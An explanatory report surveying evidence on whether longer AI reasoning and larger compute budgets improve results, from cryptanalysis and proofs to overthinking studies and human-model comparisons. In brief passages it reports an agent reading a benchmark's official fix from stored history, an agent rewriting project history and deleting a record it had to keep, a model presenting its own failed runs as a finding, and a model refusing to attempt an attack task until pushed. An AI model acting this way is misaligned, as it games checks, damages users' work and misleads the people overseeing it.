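HAWK is a digital signature scheme, used to verify who sent a message, and is designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the expected work to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million, but larger versions remain impractical to break.

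Several copies of the model worked together, reading the literature, testing ideas and exchanging messages. A human researcher occasionally advised them on organising the work but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. One copy rejected the key idea too early, and another then found a way to make it work. Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit from collaboration in experiments where a team of ten agents that shared notes beat the best of ten independent agents on eight of 12 tasks.

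*some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, points out that the attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics. Long search may be especially productive in such cases, because the model has already learned the tools and has to find the right combination. The model could also run the finished attack to check whether it recovered a key.

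Another of Anthropic's results, an improved attack on a weakened version of the encryption standard AES, was much harder to check. Claude developed the attack in about a week, writing a billion tokens, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was right. In the first runs, Claude had mostly refused to try, writing that there was nothing easy to find. Progress began after a researcher pushed it to look for new ideas, so a larger budget alone might have achieved nothing.

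The other case is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. It implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the conjecture on the third day of a run, using a non-public Anthropic model. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system improved the result twice while working on related problems.

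It is hard to say how much of this success came from the length of the run. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he does not know how much the research system contributed compared with the model. He was also surprised that the conjecture was missing from a large set of results OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, and writes, "Surely they tried it". He was only guessing, but if he is right, another strong model had failed on the same problem.

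### Why successes do not give a rate of return

The two cases show that a few days of computation can be enough for important research. They do not show how likely such a run is to succeed, because teams announce successes far more often than failures. Suppose 100 teams each give a different open problem a three-day run, and each run has a 2% chance of success. On average, two teams announce a proof and accurately report that it took three days. But the 100 runs used 300 days of computation in total, or 150 days per proof.

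A success on the third day also does not show that the third day was more productive than the first. The system might have made steady progress, or it might have had the same small chance of finding the key idea every day. Distinguishing these possibilities would require repeated runs, some of them stopped after a day.

Public lists of AI results often have the same gap. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that a community list of AI work on the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős does not give the number of problems attempted. Even researchers who report failures can leave them out when they calculate costs. *h1* (2026), a study of a theorem-proving system, reports cost only for successful attempts. All 16 runs on one Erdős problem failed with timeout errors, so that problem has no reported cost.

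Some recent projects give the number of attempts. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or 9%, with an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation per result. About 63% of the results were full solutions, or about 6% of the problems.

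*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) fixed both the problems and the budget in advance. The best system solved 3% of 68 open Erdős problems at $300 per problem, so each solution cost about $10,000 on average. Spending $10,000 on a particular problem would not necessarily solve it. Even after some additional attempts, 63 of the 68 remained open, and many of those may need far more money or a better model.

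The additional attempts suggest that larger budgets would help. Four of the solutions cost more than $300, and the system solved two of the problems only once in three attempts. But the researchers did not make the same number of attempts at every problem, so the results do not provide a returns curve. Measuring one would require running the system on all 68 problems again at, say, $3,000 each and counting how many more it solved.

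## When longer reasoning stops helping or does harm

The budget experiments in the last section mostly credited a model with the best answer it gave at any point, so extra thinking could never lower its score. But users get the final answer, which can get worse with more thinking. Researchers call this overthinking. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey, also applies the word to reasoning that continues long after it has stopped being useful, which wastes tokens but doesn't necessarily lead to fewer right answers.

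The evidence comes from several kinds of comparison that are easy to confuse. Some researchers switch a model's reasoning on or off. Others ask or force a model to reason for longer. A third group collects several answers to the same question and compares the long ones with the short ones. This last method has the same weakness as comparing a chess player's slow moves with their quick ones, because a model may write more when its attempt is already going wrong.

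### When the model does not know the fact

Reasoning for longer will not produce a fact like a stranger's birthday. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models without a search tool on factual questions from SimpleQA and FRAMES. SimpleQA questions require a single fact, such as who received an engineering award in 2010. FRAMES questions often require combining facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out the year Picasso died. The paper dates from September 2025, but a later revision includes runs up to March 2026.

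Switching reasoning on helped most of the models that allowed it:

| Correct answers | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, on | FRAMES, off | FRAMES, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 14.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 22.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 50.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 8.6% | 18.3% |

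GPT-5 gained partly by declining fewer questions, but on SimpleQA it was also right more often when it answered, 74% of the time compared with 45%.

In this paper, lengthening the reasoning improved accuracy much less than turning it on did. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high. Gemini 2.5 gained over six points on SimpleQA when its budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but mainly because the smaller budget had cut its reasoning short.

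Several models also gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer, mostly to questions they had declined to answer when they reasoned less. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got wrong rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. In one trace, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" without finding any new evidence.

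Zhao and colleagues see signs of confirmation bias here. One is that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort, but only 17% of the way through at high effort. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the percentages depend on the length of the reasoning. If the high-effort traces were eight times as long as the low-effort ones, the wrong answer at high effort took about three times as many tokens to appear.

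Majority voting over 15 separate answers barely raised accuracy for most models, but it made wrong answers less common, mainly because the majority answer was more often "I don't know".

The researchers also prove a limit on what thinking can do. If a question has m equally likely answers and the trained model holds an amount of information I about which is right, then

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

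If a model has no information about which of 1,000 possible answers is correct, its error rate must be at least 90%, however long it thinks. The bound is loose, since blind guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time. It does not rule out gains from longer reasoning when a model has stored a fact but fails to retrieve it at first. Better retrieval is probably why switching reasoning on helped GPT-5 so much.

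On 200 hard research questions, more computation helped GPT-5 mini only when it could search. With search, the extra computation raised its accuracy from 41% to 53% and halved its wrong answers. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by over ten points. Much of the benefit of more computation came from new facts, as when a doctor can order a blood test.

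### Forcing a model to continue

In 2025, Ghosal and colleagues measured overthinking in three small open models. Whenever a model tried to finish thinking, they blocked the marker that ends its reasoning and added the word "Wait". They attribute overthinking to the model's guesses becoming more spread out.

On school mathematics problems, the smallest model scored 82% when it stopped by itself after an average of 385 tokens. Its score rose to 87% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70% at about 16,000. Splitting about as many tokens among separate attempts and taking a majority vote gave 92%. Voting works well here because the model usually gets these problems right.

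The models' answers became much more varied as thinking continued, as the researchers' explanation predicts. But the method may cause much of the decline. Each "Wait" suggests that something is wrong, and by the earlier formula for revision, a model that keeps reconsidering can end up less accurate than when it started.

Effort settings are a fairer test because developers offer them to users. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, gave eight recent models the 2026 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Seven scored higher at their highest effort than at their lowest reasoning setting. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, improved from 76% to 97%. The eighth, DeepSeek V4 Flash, slipped from 96% to 95%. These results don't show the steep fall that Ghosal and colleagues produced, though newer models can still waste tokens on mathematics.

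### Distracting details

Sometimes the trouble starts with irrelevant material in the question. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) includes questions that begin by saying, for example, that you have an apple and an orange. This is followed by up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or by snippets of computer code. The question then asks how many fruits you have, and the answer is always two.

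When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to think for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% with the mathematical distractors and to about 80% with the code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 held steady with the mathematical distractors and improved with the code, so the harm depended on the model.

When the researchers sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length, DeepSeek R1 seemed to do worst. With five mathematical distractors, its accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer. That decline did not appear when the researchers asked R1 to think for longer, so R1 may simply have given longer answers when it was already going wrong.

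The two methods also gave different results on logic puzzles with many interlocking clues. Some models did better when asked to think for longer, but most models' longer sampled answers were less accurate.

The reasoning traces suggest that models tried to use every detail in the prompt, which would be sensible if the details mattered. In another task, predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but irrelevant features. A few worked examples largely fixed this by showing the models which features mattered, information that more thinking could not supply.

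Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose such failures, and accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests. A follow-up, *Lost in the Noise* (2026), found that without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two others. When misleading documents were added, longer answers were less accurate on all four. The follow-up ranked sampled answers by length, so it cannot show that length caused the errors. Removing irrelevant text from a prompt still seems a sensible precaution, and it takes less compute than extra reasoning.

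### Thoughts that are hard to put into words

People can also do worse when they put their thoughts into words. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a robbery. Those who then described the robber's face were worse at picking him out of a line-up, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In 2014 many laboratories jointly repeated the experiment and found the effect again, though it was small unless people described him shortly before the line-up.

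Timothy Wilson and Schooler reported a related effect in 1991. Students who analysed their reasons for liking or disliking several jams gave ratings that agreed less with experts' ratings. This finding rests on much less evidence than verbal overshadowing does, and disagreeing with experts about jam is not clearly a mistake.

*Mind Your Step (by Step)*, a 2024 paper by Ryan Liu and colleagues, compared language models' performance when answering directly and when reasoning step by step, on six types of task where verbal thinking can hurt people's performance. Reasoning also hurt the models at matching faces, judging whether strings of letters follow an unstated grammar, and learning categories with exceptions to the rule. It did not consistently hurt them at spotting logical inconsistencies, judging by spatial intuition, or choosing between options with many features.

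One likely reason for the difference is that models and people have different limits. A person comparing several flats can lose track of their features, while a model can reread the list. So a human failure is a reason to test a model on the same task, but it isn't enough to predict how the model will do.

Later work also finds that the effect depends on the type of question. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker meant but hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examines questions about what other people believe or intend. Longer reasoning was also associated with failure on these questions, and limiting thinking tokens reduced the problem. The effect of the limit is better evidence that longer reasoning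 causes failures, because the limit directly changes the length of the reasoning.

### Problems that outgrow the model

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) reported that reasoning models fail completely once puzzles get large enough. The Apple researchers used four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3, allowing up to 64,000 tokens.

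On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but every model scored zero on the largest ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to use fewer tokens to reason, even though they had plenty left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning scales with difficulty only up to a limit.

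*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that Claude Opus mostly wrote, argues that some of these failures came from the test. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. If each move takes five tokens to write, 13 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 14 need about 82,000, which is over the models' token limit. The reply suggests that models thought less because they were somewhat aware of such limits.

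The reply also points out that some of the puzzles were impossible. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross without leaving certain combinations together. The larger versions use a boat that holds three, and with that boat the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs, so a score of zero there doesn't measure reasoning. Neither objection explains failures on smaller, solvable puzzles whose answers fit easily within the output limit.

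A small error rate on each move can explain much of a sudden collapse in accuracy. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, however many disks there are, and never corrects a mistake. It would solve the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, about 77% of the time. Its success rate would be 36% with ten disks and under 2% with twelve.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern on simpler problems. They tested five models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on tasks such as adding a list of up to 500 numbers. Accuracy fell with the size of the problem, n, roughly as

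accuracy = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν)

where "start" is the accuracy on the smallest problems, "floor" is the accuracy on very large ones, and ν shows how large a problem the model can handle. For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If we take the start as 100% and the floor as zero, the small model would add 50 numbers correctly about 15% of the time and the large one about 87%. This is what one would expect if the models made a mistake on about 3.7% and 0.3% of the numbers respectively.

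Doubling the number of parameters raised ν for addition by about 61%. Larger models did not consistently use fewer tokens for their correct answers, but this may not hold for other models. In *When2Think* (2026), the larger of two Olmo-3 models was more accurate and used fewer tokens. The newer models in McFadyen and colleagues' study needed fewer tokens on four of six benchmarks.

Laber and colleagues varied problem size, not the thinking budget, so they did not measure returns to deliberation directly. Their results do suggest that a longer chain of reasoning can fail because each step adds another chance of an undetected mistake. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the failures to limits on the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, rather than to the difficulty of the individual steps. Under either explanation, a short program that adds the numbers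 or prints the moves would avoid the problem.

### Stock picking

Stock prices offer few of the valid cues that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition, and outcomes are so noisy that even a large benefit from reasoning would be hard to detect. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three models rank 100 American stocks on 241 days in 2024. A simulated portfolio bought the top ten, bet against the bottom ten and held each position for five days. The models saw numerical data, news, or news with the companies' names removed.

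Chen and Wang compared a low level of reasoning with none, or with the minimum the model allowed. After trading costs, all nine comparisons were inconclusive, with six estimates favouring more reasoning and three favouring less. The largest estimate was a gain of about 0.06 percentage points a day, or roughly 16 points over a trading year, with a margin of error from a loss of 18 points a year to a gain of 49. The researchers had set the smallest worthwhile gain at about 0.6 points a year, which this experiment had little chance of detecting.

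The amount of extra reasoning was also sometimes tiny. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna used about 371,000 reasoning tokens in total. If all of them came from the half of its tasks that ran at the low setting, it used about 90 tokens on each batch of 25 stocks, which is hardly a test of long deliberation.

One result did show harm. When the researchers repeated the experiment three times on 48 of the dates, reasoning lowered the DeepSeek model's returns in all three runs if company names were removed from the news, by about 0.09 percentage points a day overall. But the repeats added no new market days, and the estimate for the full year was slightly positive. If the nine checks of this kind were independent, there would also be about a 20% chance of at least one showing harm by luck.

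*Quant-Arena* (2026) tested models on designing trading strategies, and six of nine scored best below their highest effort setting. This is weak evidence of overthinking because each model had about four settings. If effort made no difference, the highest setting would come out best for only about two of the nine models by chance, and it did so for three.

### When higher effort fails a task that lower effort solved

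Sun and colleagues found that models often fail some tasks at higher effort that they solved at lower effort. On the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed at least one task at their highest effort that they had solved at their lowest. When GPT-5.6-sol went from its second-highest tested setting to its highest, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at the lower setting.

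Chance alone can produce such losses, so they are not evidence that higher effort made particular tasks harder. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either setting, it will succeed at the lower setting and fail at the higher one 16% of the time. Even if higher effort raises the chance to 90%, this will still happen 8% of the time, or on about seven of 89 tasks. The researchers ran each of these tasks only once per setting. They also ran a separate set of coding tasks four times per setting, and report that losses occurred at rates comparable to chance.

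Average scores mostly rose with effort. The table compares the lowest reasoning setting with the highest one tested:

| Model | Terminal-Bench, lowest | Terminal-Bench, highest | SWE-Bench Pro, lowest | SWE-Bench Pro, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49% | 71% | 48% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 65% | 74% | 50% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 76% | 82% | 59% | 59% |
| Inkling | 31% | 37% | 25% | 55% |
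| Kimi K3 | 78% | 73% | 55% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56% | 70% | 55% | 73% |

The SWE-Bench Pro scores cover only 44 software tasks, so each task is worth more than two percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 solved three fewer tasks at its highest effort than at its lowest, and GLM-5.2 solved five fewer. The scoring may have contributed to these drops, because a correct solution counted as a failure if it cost more than $5, and higher effort generally costs more.

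These scores come from a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. In the original version, an agent could find the official fix in the project's stored history. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at its highest effort. Its score rose from 61% to 77% between those settings in the original version, but was 59% at both in the corrected one. Much of the apparent gain from longer reasoning may therefore have come from looking up the official fix more often.

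More effort also gives an agent more opportunities to break something. One task was to remove sensitive information from a software project. GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort setting, but at maximum effort it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to keep. It checked its work more often in the failed run, but those checks did not cover what the official test required.

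Long runs can fail by running out of time. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 attempted 25 hard coding tasks at three effort levels. All six timeouts and all four empty answers occurred at the two higher levels. The benefits of effort were also unstable. The highest level solved six tasks that low effort failed, but this difference recurred on only three of them when the researchers repeated the runs.

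A user with a reliable checker can start at low effort and retry at the highest effort only if the first attempt fails. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83% to 89% and reduced the cost by 17%. Part of the gain comes from having two attempts. On the separate set of coding tasks, two attempts at high effort succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 77% for one at low effort and one at high, but cost about 60% more.

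Without a checker, someone has to choose the effort level in advance. Sun and colleagues let models choose it after reading the task description, and the models' choices were not consistently better than random.

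## Humans and models on the same tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from testing people and models on different tasks. Chess players got extra minutes on a position and language models got extra tokens on mathematics, so any difference in the results could come from the tasks as much as from the people or models. Some researchers have given people and models the same problems.

### Problems that take longer for both

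In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared how long people took to solve a problem with how many tokens a reasoning model wrote before answering it. The model wrote more tokens on problems that took people longer. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that, of the seven types of problem tested, arithmetic took the least effort for both and the ARC puzzles took the most. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

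Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that human time and the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces had an average correlation of 0.57 among problems of the same type, and a correlation of 0.97 across the averages for the seven types. The 0.97 rests on only seven points, and almost any sensible measure of effort would put simple sums at one end and ARC puzzles at the other. The within-type correlation is a harder test, and a value of 0.57 means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in human time.

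Human thinking time and model token counts are also correlated in everyday guesswork. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, asked 120 people and seven reasoning models to choose the better of two explanations for a short story. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two explanations were that Alec had jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone had rung during a performance. After accounting for problem length, the correlations between human time and tokens ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for the reasoning models. The correlation was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning training, but the difference between that and R1's correlation could have been due to chance.

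People and models also tended to fail on the same stories. People chose correctly 82.5% of the time on stories R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on stories it got wrong. Guessing would give 50%, so the right answers to some of these stories may be debatable. Shared failures on such questions would be weak evidence that people and models think alike.

Hu and Wang summarise three published objections to de Varda and colleagues' study. First, two systems can behave alike for different reasons. Second, the written tokens may help to produce an answer without recording the computation behind it. The third objection comes from Ivan Vankov and colleagues, who varied the effort setting of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and found that its accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks, and that it wrote long traces for problems as trivial as 2 + 2. De Varda and colleagues replied that the link is a regularity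 in behaviour and does not depend on a shared mechanism.

Hu and Wang tried to settle part of this by running two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort. The link with human time was almost the same at all three settings, but many of the traces also stayed about the same length. On arithmetic, the setting had practically no effect on trace length, so we can learn little from the experiment about extra deliberation. Their finding that harder sums drew longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons is more useful, because a general habit of writing too much would not explain it. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since adding three numbers takes more text than adding two.

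Reasoning models, like people, put more work into harder problems, but this does not show whether the extra work helps. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) address that question more directly in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, using a task that separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions from it. They gave the task to people and a range of models, and found that extended reasoning was the main determinant of strong performance, with large gains in the use of evidence.

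### Knowing when to give up

In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) distinguishes sensitivity to difficulty (giving harder problems more thought) from the allocation of further work (which attempts continue once a problem has turned out to be hard). Two thinkers can agree on which problems are hard but allocate further work very differently. To study allocation, Wang used de Varda and colleagues' data to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

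The table shows how much longer or shorter the successful attempts were, calculated from Wang's separate estimates for people and for six reasoning models:

| Task | People's successes, compared with failures | Models' successes, compared with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (ARC) | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive questions about short stories | 11% longer (could be chance) | 28% shorter |
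| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On the visual puzzles, people who succeeded had usually worked for longer than people who failed, while models wrote more when they failed. The pattern was similar on the intuitive questions. On relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models, though the result for models is shaky because each made only five to eight errors. When Wang analysed both groups together on the problems they shared, the models' successful attempts were about 39% shorter.

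On any given visual puzzle, people's successes tend to take longer than their failures. In the raw data, the two take about equally long because easy puzzles are quick and usually solved. A similar mix of easy and hard positions may explain the finding that professional chess players choose worse moves after longer thought.

It can't explain why the Canadian medical graduates' faster diagnoses were more accurate, even among diagnoses of the same case. The difference may come from the tasks. A doctor who recognises a disease can answer at once, and one who doesn't may gain little from rereading the case, whereas someone solving a visual puzzle can test one rule after another until one fits.

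Giving up probably explains part of the human pattern. Among failed attempts at the visual puzzles, the quickest quarter involved a median of 16 changes to the answer grid and the slowest quarter 79, so some people stopped after doing little while others worked hard and still failed. When Wang accounted for the number of changes, the extra time on successful attempts fell from 27% to about 13%. But colouring in a correct answer also takes time, so this adjustment may remove some drawing time as well as some of the effect of persistence.

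Models tend to keep generating text. On the visual puzzles, their failed traces contained more hedging words, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length. On relational reasoning, failed traces contained more repetition. Neither finding shows that hedging or repetition causes failure, since a model may hedge because it has found no workable rule. But the findings do suggest that some of the extra text repeated earlier reasoning.

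Wang offers two explanations for this persistence. A model may treat further search as promising for longer than a person would, or its training may have rewarded features of long answers that don't improve accuracy. Incentives also differ, because persistence takes up a person's own time, whereas a model rewarded only for correct answers has no incentive to stop early.

None of this measures how much thinking longer improves the results. Suppose a thinker can solve 50 of 100 puzzles within five minutes and five more within twenty. If it works on each unsolved puzzle until the twenty-minute limit, its 45 failures all last twenty minutes, far longer than most of its successes. If it could recognize those 45 puzzles and drop each after a minute, its failures would be much shorter, but it would still solve 55. The second stopping rule would save 855 minutes, but the returns to deliberation are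 the same in both cases.

The same caution applies to comparisons across questions. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds on the oral surgery questions it got right and 2.5 seconds on those it got wrong, while GPT-4o, which answers directly, showed no difference in response time. Harder questions could easily account for o3's longer times on wrong answers.

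Wang's data have other limits. They compare different models, because each model attempted each problem only once. They also compare different people, and conscientious people may both work longer and do better. The models also failed most of the visual puzzles. R1 solved 61 of the 298 that Wang could score, and another model solved 20 of 400. Newer models that solve most of them might allocate effort differently.

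Wang proposes measuring the returns directly by randomly assigning token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem. The AISI experiments described earlier similarly followed runs up to large budgets, but no people worked on the same tasks.

### Experts and agents with more hours

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, compared human experts with AI agents on open-ended engineering problems from machine learning research, using time budgets of 2, 8 and 32 hours. The best agents scored well above the experts with 2 hours, but the experts were slightly ahead with 8 and clearly ahead with 32. The agents of that time quickly reached a decent solution and then improved slowly, while people improved more in the later hours.

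The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts by several experts, so some of the experts' gain came from taking the best attempt. By the earlier formula for parallel attempts, the best of four should score about one standard deviation above the average. This makes the result weaker evidence about how one person's work improves between the eighth hour and the thirty-second. Four experts may well try different approaches, and if one agent's runs resemble each other more closely, repeating them will add less.

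Later models can use much larger token budgets. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks, and it made progress that earlier models could not.

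These results suggest that much of the early stalling in RE-Bench was a weakness of 2024's agents. They do not show that agents now make better use of additional hours than people do, because none of these tests measured experts on the same tasks with several time limits. Agents also still slow down. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on open-ended problems, they eventually improved more slowly than fresh attempts would have.

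### Longer jobs and deeper thought

A large token budget may mean that a model thought hard about a problem, or only that the task had many steps. A chess game of 60 moves takes longer than one of 30 even if the players think no harder about each move.

AISI's figures help to separate the two. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking puzzles, AISI found the fewest tokens that any agent in the data had needed to succeed, and compared them with how long a skilled person would take. The relationship was roughly a power law:

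fewest tokens = c × (human time)^k

where c is a constant and k was between about 0.7 and 1.0. If k is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. If k is 0.7, it needs only about five times as many, so the tokens per hour of human work fall by half.

We would expect this pattern if most of the tokens went into doing the work. An agent that has to inspect twenty files needs more tokens than one that has to inspect two, even if it thinks no harder about each file. The pattern holds even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, and AISI takes this as evidence that the task itself requires a minimum number of tokens and that waste doesn't fully explain the pattern.

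The cost of inference is better judged as a share of what a person would charge for the same job than by token count, which also rises with the size of the task. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour. If one agent does a one-hour job for $10 and a newer agent does a 20-hour job for $200, the second bill is twenty times larger, but both are 10% of the human cost. If a user instead spends $200 on the one-hour job by having the first agent retry it to raise its chance of success, the computation costs twice as much as the expert.

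Only the second case, where the task stays the same and the budget grows, counts as deliberation for a returns curve. Spending on longer jobs can keep growing without making AI less competitive, provided that models can do those jobs, but spending more and more on the same job soon makes it cheaper to hire a person.

For any one model, the cost probably rises roughly in line with the human cost up to some task length, and much more steeply after that. With better models, the steep rise would start at longer tasks. AISI's data fit this picture but are a weak test of it, because they include only tasks that some agent solved and leave out those on which agents used up huge budgets and still failed.

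In another of AISI's results, raising one recent model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of hacking task it could complete 80% of the time from about 40 minutes to about four hours. The budget grew twentyfold but task length grew only about sixfold, so the tokens needed rose more than in proportion to task length. Part of the extra budget probably went into retries and harder thinking. This result is not quite comparable with the earlier one, though, because succeeding 80% of the time is much more demanding than succeeding once using few tokens.

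The exponent itself is still provisional:

- AISI tested the relationship only in hacking and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.
- Many agents solve the short tasks, which gives more chances of finding an unusually cheap success. Few solve the long ones. This would make the fitted line look steeper than it should.
- AISI's own illustration does not fit the exponent well. It puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens and an hour-long task at millions. Even going from 9,000 tokens to one million is a 111-fold increase for 60 times as much human time, which implies an exponent of about 1.15. The illustration may describe typical runs, with the exponent coming from the cheapest ones.

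The time people take on a task also reflects both its length and its difficulty. A person might spend an hour copying figures into a spreadsheet or an hour stuck on a single puzzle. De Varda and colleagues' problems have the same ambiguity, because some have more steps than others. One way to separate length from difficulty would be to time people carrying out a solution they already know, and subtract that from the time they take when they don't know it.

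### Tasks without an answer key

Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check. In November 2026, METR and the research group Epoch AI both reported on work that needs more judgement.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, presents tests of public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays MIT Technology Review's report on the results. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

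Epoch AI gave models work that its own employees do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded it by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an October round, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks like coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones.

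In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It missed this clear warning sign and presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in the November round. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard.

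Weak judgement would also limit the returns to deliberation on such work, because a model that cannot identify its best draft gains little from writing more drafts.

Kahneman and Klein's condition that skilled intuition needs practice with clear, fast feedback may plausibly explain the gap between coding and judgement tasks. Developers can easily reward a model for a program that passes its tests, but rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder when nobody will know for a year whether it was good. A model trained this way should develop better judgement about code than about research plans.

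People and models learn which patterns to trust from feedback during training, and they use feedback during a task to see whether their latest attempt worked. A chess player gets plenty of feedback in training but almost none while choosing a move. A coding agent with a test suite gets both kinds, and a model planning a research project may get neither. If the research plan scores poorly, we cannot tell from the score which kind was missing.

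Other explanations fit the results about as well:

- **Training coverage.** Models have seen huge amounts of code and probably very few tests of AI systems alongside an expert's verdict on each. They might do badly at designing such tests even if feedback on them were fast.
- **Task length.** METR's update added much longer tasks as well as more open-ended ones. A model that makes an uncorrected mistake once an hour will fail most day-long tasks, whether or not they require judgement.
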